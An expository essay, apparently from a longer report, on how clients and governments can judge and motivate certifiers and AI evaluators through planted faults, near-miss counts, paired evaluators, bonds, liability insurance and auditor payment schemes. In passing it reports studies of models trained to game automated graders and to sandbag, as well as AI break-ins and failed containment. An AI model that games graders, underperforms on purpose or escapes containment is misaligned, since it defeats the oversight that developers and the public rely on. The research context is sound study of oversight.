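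AI researchers have planted faults in models too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate into recipes where it did not belong. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, and they could question the model and examine its internal workings and training data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

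A client who looked only at the score would have ranked the fourth team last, although that team may have worked just as hard as the others. Clients should therefore compare evaluators on the same planted fault with the same access. The result also suggests that even a careful evaluator could miss this kind of fault with only ordinary access, which is what most outside evaluators get.

Some planted faults are so hard to find that they can't distinguish careful evaluators from lax ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and a second team could not reliably identify them. If even careful evaluators find a fault only one time in ten, and lax ones find it one time in 20, a client learns almost nothing from an evaluator finding none out of five.

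A rival evaluator or a government institute would be better placed than the developer to plant the fault, because a developer that prefers a lenient evaluator can choose easy faults or leak the answers. Even a neutral tester would have to make the altered model look like an ordinary one, because an evaluator that suspects a test will work harder than usual.

### Counting refusals

Clients can also judge certifiers by the faults those certifiers find in their ordinary work. In the illustrative model, the careful certifier refuses about nine products in every 100, so a certifier that has examined 32 products and refused none is about 20 times as likely to be lax as careful. At the model's pace, a certifier would examine 32 products in less than two years.

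This assumes that both certifiers receive the same mix of products, but clients with doubtful products tend to prefer the lenient certifier, as California's motorists did.

Suppose that 20 of 200 products are faulty, and that two certifiers examine 100 products each. The careful certifier gets two of the faulty products and detects 90% of the faulty products it examines. The lax one gets the other 18 and detects 10%. Each refuses 1.8% of its products on average, but the lax certifier passes about 16 faulty products and the careful one passes 0.2. If the lax certifier detected slightly more of them, it would have the higher refusal rate and look like the stricter of the two.

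Outsiders could compare certifiers fairly by adjusting for the riskiness of their clients, but if they could see that risk, they would hardly need the certifiers. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, works better because it gives each certifier a similar mix of clients on average. The figures can still mislead if clients choose whether to seek a certificate. About 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants tended not to submit.

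A lax certifier can also make itself look strict by turning away a few small clients whose fees it doesn't need, or by filling its reports with trivial findings such as a missing signature. Counting only serious findings helps somewhat, provided somebody other than the certifier decides what is serious.

Clients can judge a certifier better by looking at the faults that others later find and checking what share of them the certifier had reported. If maintenance workers find ten cracks in boilers within a month of inspection, and the inspector had noted two of them, his detection rate is poor however many boilers he has refused to certify.

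### Paying attention to near misses

Near misses are faults that come to light after certification without hurting anyone, and they should be more common than disasters. In the illustrative model, only one in ten of the faults that certifiers miss ever causes a disaster. If half of the missed faults show up as near misses, a careful certifier has a near miss after 0.5% of its certificates and a lax one after 5%. After 65 certificates, or a little over three years, a record free of near misses would be 20 times as likely from a careful certifier as from a lax one.

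People do not always treat near misses as warnings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one whose mission failed. In a second exercise, participants who had learned of earlier near misses took more risks when steering a vehicle on Mars.

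NASA's managers reasoned the same way about the eroded O-rings before the loss of Challenger. If a worker notices a crack in a boiler before it bursts, a client who hears about it may likewise conclude that the safety system works, even though an inspector had passed the boiler a week earlier. The remedy is to decide which events count against a certifier before anyone knows how those events will end.

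Near-miss rates also depend on how much certifiers report. If a careful certifier has near misses after 0.5% of its certificates and a lax one after 5%, both will report 0.5% if the careful one reports them all and the lax one reports a tenth. Publishing the figures could even hurt the careful certifier, which may be the only one keeping count. Reports from users and workers are therefore more useful than those from certifiers. Raji and colleagues note that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at their next inspection. They recommend a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, like those for aviation and medicines. However, they warn that some groups complain less. Residents of poor neighbourhoods, for example, report fewer problems with their streets, so a certifier of products used by such people could look better than it is.

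### Two evaluators, one system

Two certifiers who examine the same system can check each other. Suppose evaluator A finds 20 faults in an AI model, evaluator B finds 15, and 12 faults appear on both lists. A found 12 of B's 15, which suggests that A finds about 80% of faults. B found 12 of A's 20, which suggests a rate of about 60%. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake from two catches. If A's 20 faults are about 80% of the total, the model has about 25. The evaluators found 23 between them, so two are probably still undiscovered.

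The estimate is reliable only if the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, analyse what happens when they are not. If each of two evaluators misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two evaluators each miss 10% of faults, they both miss 1% of faults when their errors are independent and 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the second evaluator adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises the equivalent above two.

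Ghanem and Al-Bander focus mostly on AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor built from the same underlying model as the system it audits will probably share that system's blind spots. They cite research in which nine AI judges from seven different families amounted to only about two independent votes. Their own estimates of how many faults a typical audit misses rest on assumed values, but the formula above doesn't depend on those values. Human evaluators can share blind spots too, such as when they use the same published tests or the developer gives them the same tools.

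Some faults are also harder to find than others, which makes both evaluators look better than they are. Suppose a model has 20 easy faults, each of which an evaluator finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, each of which it finds 5% of the time. Each evaluator will find about 19 faults, and about 16 of them will be the same. Judging by this overlap, each will appear to have found roughly 85% of an estimated 22 faults, when it has really found less than half of 40.

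A second evaluator is most valuable when it measures things the first does not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology may have been careful about everything it measured when it tested commercial facial recognition, but for years it didn't compare error rates across racial groups. Raji and colleagues recount that it overlooked differences of up to a hundredfold until an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, drew attention to the issue.

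A lax evaluator can most easily pass as careful by copying the careful one's report, so both should submit their findings before either sees the other's. Duplicating the evaluation also doubles the cost and requires the developer to give both evaluators access.

Publishing methods is a cheaper way to let others judge the work, and it lets other researchers try to repeat it. The report should also state what the evaluator could not examine. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of a single assessment and included no independent test of its data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report, according to Raji and colleagues. If a report leaves out the limits on the auditor's access, a phrase such as "independently audited" can suggest that the auditor did far more than it did.

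Disclosure has its own weaknesses. Developers can train a model to do well on a published test, so evaluators have good reason to keep some questions secret. An evaluator can also claim to have done work it did not do, unless somebody inspects its logs. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can influence whether an assessment is published, so the reports that appear may be the flattering ones.

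### Whether the skill carries over

All these methods measure how well a certifier finds faults that somebody has thought of, or that are common enough to count. The fault that causes a disaster may be neither. An inspector could find every planted crack and still miss a kind of corrosion that nobody had described.

Planting faults also changes the task by making faults more common. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target among other objects on a screen, a simplified version of searching bags. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A test in which five of ten items are faulty may therefore overstate how well an inspector does in ordinary work, where faults are rarer. Scattering a few faults among hundreds of sound items would be a fairer test but would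 take longer.

The oil company BP made a similar mistake with common accidents. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, the former US secretary of state. The panel concluded that the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. Preventing falls and cuts takes different work from preventing explosions, so the lower injury rates were little evidence that an explosion had become less likely.

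The objection is weaker for laxity than for skill. A certifier that skips routine checks, even though they are easy and others might notice the omission, is unlikely to be doing the obscure ones. A poor result on planted faults is therefore strong evidence against a certifier, while a good result is weaker evidence in its favour, because a shrewd certifier may do only the checks that people test.

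Suppose that of 100 certifiers, 60 are careful, 30 are lax about everything, and ten are careful only about the faults that testers usually plant. If each takes the test of five planted faults, about 42 will find them all, including one that is lax about everything and six that are careful only about the usual faults. The chance that a certifier cuts corners somewhere is 40% before the test and 16% among those that pass. Further tests of the same kind can't push it much below 14%, because certifiers that are careful about the usual faults pass as often as those that are careful about everything.

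Testers can lower that floor by changing the faults they plant. They can copy near misses from other industries or ask rival evaluators to invent problems that are hard to find. A certifier that cannot predict the test has to do most of the real work to pass it. Testers still can't plant a fault that nobody has imagined, but such a fault would probably escape careful and lax certifiers alike, so choosing a careful certifier would not protect against it.

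## Bonds, liability and insurance against lax certification

A certifier that expects nobody to re-check its work may still be careful if a disaster would cost it enough. Clients or a government could raise that cost by requiring a bond, which is money the certifier deposits with a third party and loses if a system it passed causes a disaster.

### How large the bond has to be

A shortcut pays if the saving exceeds what the certifier expects to lose by taking it. The bond removes the gain when the two are equal:

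extra risk of disaster × bond = saved cost,

so the bond has to be the saved cost divided by the extra risk. In the illustrative model, a lax certifier saves $200,000 on each certificate and raises the risk of disaster from 0.1% to 1%. The bond is therefore $200,000 / 0.009, or about $22 million.

A careful certifier has to post the same bond as a lax one, since nobody can tell them apart. Suppose one bond covers all 20 certificates a year, and the money in it earns five percentage points a year less than it would elsewhere. That costs the certifier about $1.1 million a year, or $56,000 per certificate. On each certificate, a careful certifier also has a 0.1% chance of losing the bond through bad luck, which costs another $22,000 on average. The total of $78,000 is less than its profit of $100,000 per certificate before the bond, so it can stay in business.

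| Per certificate | Disasters as in the model | Disasters ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk from being lax | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Bond required | $22 million | $222 million |
| Cost of tying up the money | $56,000 | $556,000 |
| Careful certifier's expected forfeit | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Careful certifier's profit after these costs | $22,000 | a loss of $478,000 |

If disasters are ten times rarer, the bond has to be ten times larger. The expected forfeit stays the same, but the cost of tying up the money rises tenfold, and the careful certifier leaves. With the other figures unchanged, it can afford the bond only if its own risk is above about 0.07% per certificate, not far below the original 0.1%. Imperfect investigation has a similar effect. If investigators trace only half of all disasters to the certifier, the bond in the original example has to double to $44 million and would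 cost $133,000 per certificate.

The careful certifier could raise its fee. In the case with rarer disasters, it would break even at about $878,000 per certificate, more than twice the current fee. It could also build up the bond from its own profits, which would take 11 years for the smaller bond and 111 years for the larger.

### Two routes to the same result

Foster and Young found that a deposit large enough to deter an unskilled fund manager also drives away a skilled one, who could have earned more by investing the money himself. This is true however likely a crash is. Careful certifiers have no special talent for investing, so a bond can deter lax certifiers and keep careful ones when disasters are fairly common. When disasters are rare enough, the bond must be so large that losing the ordinary return on it drives careful certifiers away too.

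The certifier's future business complicates the comparison because it works like a bond the owner has already posted. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a careful certifier's future business is worth $28.6 million, which is more than the $22 million needed, so the owner has no reason to be lax even without a bond. At 10% it is worth only $16.7 million, and the owner is tempted to be lax. But if the money in the bond also costs him 10% a year, the bond costs $133,000 per certificate, which he can't afford.

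If tying up money in a bond costs an owner his full discount rate, he will post the bond only if his future business is worth more than the bond. In that case, the fear of losing the business already keeps him careful. A bond therefore changes behaviour only if tying up the money costs less than the owner's discount rate, for example because the third party pays interest on it. An owner who discounts at 10% and earns 5% on the deposit loses only the difference, and the $22 million bond works for him. With the rarer disasters, the difference would have to be below 0.7% a year for a bond to work.

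### Penalties that nobody can collect

A court could instead demand the money after a disaster, which would spare careful certifiers the cost of tying it up. But a certifier that owns $5 million cannot pay $222 million. In the version with rarer disasters, a shortcut would then cost it $4,500 on average in penalties and save it $200,000. Doubling the penalty would not change either figure. Shavell (1986) analysed this difficulty for accidents in general in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, where "judgment-proof" is the legal term for a party that cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay.

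Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considered two remedies. The one closer to a bond is a minimum asset requirement, which bars people from a dangerous activity unless they own a certain amount. This keeps out people who would take too little care because they have little to lose. It also keeps out some who should be allowed to take part, because their activity does more good than harm even though they are less careful than they should be.

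Shavell found that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm, because people who own almost enough to pay for the harm behave almost as well as those who own enough. Excluding them prevents very little harm and sacrifices whatever good they do. A $222 million requirement would exclude nearly every small laboratory, however conscientious, along with nonprofit AI evaluators that have a few dozen staff.

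In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh reached a harsher conclusion by assuming that care makes an accident less severe, rather than less likely as in Shavell's model. They showed that it can then be best to ban from the activity anyone who could not pay for the full harm. Most of a boiler inspector's work prevents explosions, which fits Shavell's model better. An evaluator that tests whether a developer could shut down a misbehaving AI system is partly helping to limit how severe an accident would be, as in Kim and Koh's model.

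### Why an insurer has to look

Shavell's other remedy is compulsory insurance. In his example, a person who owns $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm.

Insurance also spreads the cost of capital. If 100 certifiers shared one $222 million fund, each would pay about $5,600 per certificate for the capital instead of $556,000, plus a premium for the risk. A fund that size could run out if several disasters happened together, but careful certifiers could afford to join it.

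However, the insurer now loses the money after a disaster, so the certifier is careful only if the premium depends on its care. With the rarer disasters, a fair premium is about $22,000 per certificate for a careful certifier and $222,000 for a lax one. The $200,000 difference equals what laxity saves. If the insurer cannot tell them apart and one certifier in ten is lax, it charges everyone about $42,000. The lax certifier then keeps nearly all of its savings, and each careful one pays $20,000 towards disasters caused by lax certifiers. Shavell showed that when insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance may do more harm than good and be worse than a simple asset requirement.

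Bauer, who writes from a compliance firm, reached a related result about professionals who use AI tools. In his model, a professional promises to pay the client if an AI error gets through. The promise costs less for a competent professional, who catches more errors, so a large enough promise can show competence. But if an insurer covers part of the promise without checking the professional, it charges competent and incompetent professionals the same for that part, so the client can't use it to tell them apart. Bauer concludes that insurance strengthens such a promise as evidence of competence only in proportion to how well the insurer monitors the people it covers.

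A certifier that advertises $100 million of insurance has proved little unless the insurer inspects its work. An insurer can demand to see files as a condition of cover, and it can re-check samples or plant faults without asking the certifier's clients. It may also be the best protection against self-deception. A certifier that sincerely believes a test is unnecessary won't be deterred by a bond, but it would have to persuade an insurer with its own money at risk.

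### Weil's proposal for AI

In July 2026 Weil proposed making this the main form of oversight for frontier AI. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and their insurers would replace the private verifiers that developers would hire under most American bills. The insurer could employ the same specialists or pay an independent evaluator. The evaluator would then work not for the developer but for a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

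Weil points out that fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Insurers also built the inspection systems for boilers. American car insurers, who pay for crashes, fund an institute that rates the safety of cars.

The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, which Weil argues it could do without judging which AI models are safe. Each policy would cover everything a developer did for a year. The insurer would have to reassess the risk if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to release a model's weights so that anyone could run it. Insurers would charge more for systems they could not evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open.

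A common objection is that nobody has enough data to price such risks. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up insurance pools for nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Ordinary liability policies began to exclude harm from generative AI in January 2026, but specialised AI policies exist, and Bauer reports that their limits reached tens of millions of dollars in 2025 and 2026. Cover of that size might replace the $22 million bond in the example but not the $222 million one.

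Weil's argument is strongest for harms that happen often enough for insurers to lose money on them. An insurer that underprices chatbot errors will receive claims within a year or two and correct its prices. He concedes that, for very rare catastrophes, insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor". The event would probably never happen, and if it did, the insurer could not pay.

### Insurers can hide tail risk too

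An insurer in that position is like the bond guarantor in Rajan's speech, who collected premiums and looked brilliant until the borrower defaulted. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. It could charge $2 million a year, report a profit, and have a 99.8% chance of going 20 years without a claim.

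A more cautious rival that charged $20 million would lose its customers. Competition among insurers would push the premium towards 1% of the expected harm, and the developer would have almost no financial reason to reduce the risk. The insurer might inspect the developer thoroughly for everyday hazards and barely check for the catastrophic one, because checking costs money and the result would hardly affect its expected loss.

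Solvency rules only partly solve this. To know whether $10 billion is enough, a supervisor has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, which takes the expertise that Weil's scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Still, an insurer that could lose $10 billion has more reason to be careful than an audit firm worth $10 million, so the comparison with a paid auditor is a little unfair to insurers.

Weil's several answers to these extreme risks include requiring insurers to publish their risk assessments and making them liable for false ones. Liability would have its usual limits after a catastrophe, but publication could help beforehand by letting outsiders compare insurers' reasoning and ask why it differs.

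He also suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. The Price-Anderson Act does this for nuclear power by requiring the operators of all other licensed reactors to contribute after an accident at one. If five AI developers could each pay $200 billion, victims could collect up to $1 trillion, and each developer would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. Rivals may know better than any insurer which shortcuts are tempting, but they would need access to one another's systems, which competitors are reluctant to give. The nuclear precedent isn't evidence that shared liability is enough by itself, because a federal regulator also inspects American reactors.

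Public money could cover part of the remaining losses, as it does for terrorism in the United States under a law that caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. This would help victims but give insurers no extra reason to be careful, because taxpayers would bear that part of the losses.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's most useful suggestion for certifiers may be that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a developer's conduct nearly caused a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the risk the developer took.

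Suppose a practice has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, and one near miss in 1,000 would have become a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million. A developer that had to pay $1 billion for each near miss would also pay $10 million on average, and a large developer could pay $1 billion.

The same method reduces the bond needed. With the near-miss rates used earlier, 0.5% for a careful certifier and 5% for a lax one, a bond forfeited after a near miss needs to be only $200,000 / 0.045, or about $4.4 million, and would cost the careful certifier about $33,000 per certificate. If disasters are ten times rarer only because faults are less likely to cause harm, near misses are as common as before, and the bond stays at $4.4 million. This is the only penalty considered here that a careful certifier can afford regardless of how rare disasters are.

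Penalties for near misses depend on somebody reporting the near miss. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins by searching its own test records. A company that expected a $1 billion bill for each discovery might decide not to search. Courts would also have to estimate how close the event came to a catastrophe, and an estimate ten times too high would make the damages ten times too high. The penalties would work better with outside reporting, or with a much larger penalty for concealing a near miss.

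Weil thinks the case for insurance doesn't depend on solving the problem of extreme risks, because most of the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security against theft of models and closer monitoring of what they do, also make catastrophes less likely. He cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, where weakened safeguards and failed containment caused limited harm and could also contribute to a much worse one. His argument is plausible for escapes and hacking, but less so for biological weapons, where small incidents may never occur. A company can also reduce common accidents while neglecting the causes of an explosion, as BP did at its refineries.

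### Paying auditors for what they catch

A government could reward certifiers for what they find instead of punishing them for what they miss. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) used a mathematical model to compare two ways of doing this for AI auditors.

Each auditor in the model chooses whether to be strict by investing in good methods, which costs one unit more than being lax. In the main example, a strict auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one never does. AI companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to be safe. The government can't tell strict auditors from lax ones, so it has to pay them based on outcomes. Auditors and companies gradually copy their most successful peers.

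The first scheme pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. It fails because companies behave safely when they face a strict auditor. The strict auditor then has nobody to catch, so it earns no bounty, however large the bounty is, and ends up one unit worse off than a lax rival. Auditors give up being strict, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

The second scheme pays every auditor a fixed sum and takes it back if the auditor passes an unsafe company, so strict auditors with safe clients keep the money. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being strict, and with a payment of 1.2 units many auditors in the model became strict. The effect disappeared when even a fifth of the money was paid as bounties instead. The scheme also worked less well when Bova and colleagues reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to ten, which is a concern because there are few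 frontier developers.

The second scheme depends on the government discovering what the auditor missed, which it always does in the model. If only one missed violation in 100 came to light, a lax auditor would keep its payment 99% of the time, so the payment would have to be 100 times the cost of being strict. The calculation is the same as for the bond, except that the government puts up the money. Careful auditors would no longer have to tie up their capital, but taxpayers would pay a very large sum to stop auditors from making a small saving. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies themselves.

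Outside the model, bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when their clients are safe and there is little to find. Bova and colleagues warn that false findings would ruin auditors' credibility and could encourage unsafe behaviour, presumably because an honest company would get no credit for its efforts. They add that a rating system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the best scores to auditors who report the most problems. Clients could create the same temptation by judging certifiers on how many products they refuse.

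### Careful certifiers who leave or refuse everything

Heavy penalties also fall on careful certifiers who are unlucky. In an appendix, Bova and colleagues show that a large enough fine for a negligent auditor can nearly eliminate lax auditing in their model. They warn that if good auditors were also likely to be fined, there would probably be no auditors at all.

A certifier that stays in the market may protect itself by refusing sound products. With a $22 million bond and a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, each approval costs even a careful certifier an expected $22,000, while a refusal costs it nothing. Only the fear of losing clients would then stop it from refusing every product it had the slightest doubt about. An AI evaluator can protect itself more easily by narrowing its verdict until it guarantees almost nothing, and a developer could still cite the evaluation in its system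 card.

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a legal study of AI certifiers, makes a broader case against strict liability, which would make a certifier pay for harm even if it had done nothing wrong. Courts have worried about open-ended liability for auditors since at least 1931, when the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Langenbucher thinks the problem is worse for AI. Auditors apply settled accounting rules, but terms such as "fairness" have no agreed meaning in AI testing, so neither a certifier nor its insurer can predict which verdicts a court will later call wrong. Nervous certifiers may then recommend costly precautions that do little good. Certifiers that cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones will also charge everyone more, which penalises the honest clients.

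A court could instead punish only negligent certifiers. It can examine a certifier's files more closely than clients can, because it investigates a single certifier after a known disaster. If courts never made mistakes, careful certifiers would forfeit nothing, which would save them $22,000 per certificate in the example. They would still bear the much larger cost of tying up money in a bond, because without one the court could take only what the certifier owned.

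Courts do make mistakes, or at least disagree, about whether a certifier was negligent. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical kind. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed the company under European product-safety law. A woman who sued TÜV argued that it had made no surprise inspections and that checking the company's invoices would have exposed the fraud. As Langenbucher recounts, the European Court of Justice decided in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or check invoices, and left the question of damages to national courts. Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had done what the law required. French courts found it negligent for the same work, which opened the way to compensation for thousands of women.

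The EU's AI Act requires the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, unless a member state takes on the liability. Langenbucher finds it unclear whether the insurance has to cover claims by people harmed by a badly certified system, and thinks it more likely covers only claims by the developer. If so, it would protect the developer, who chose the certifier, but not the other people harmed, who had no say in the choice. For medical devices, the EU requires certifiers to make unannounced visits.
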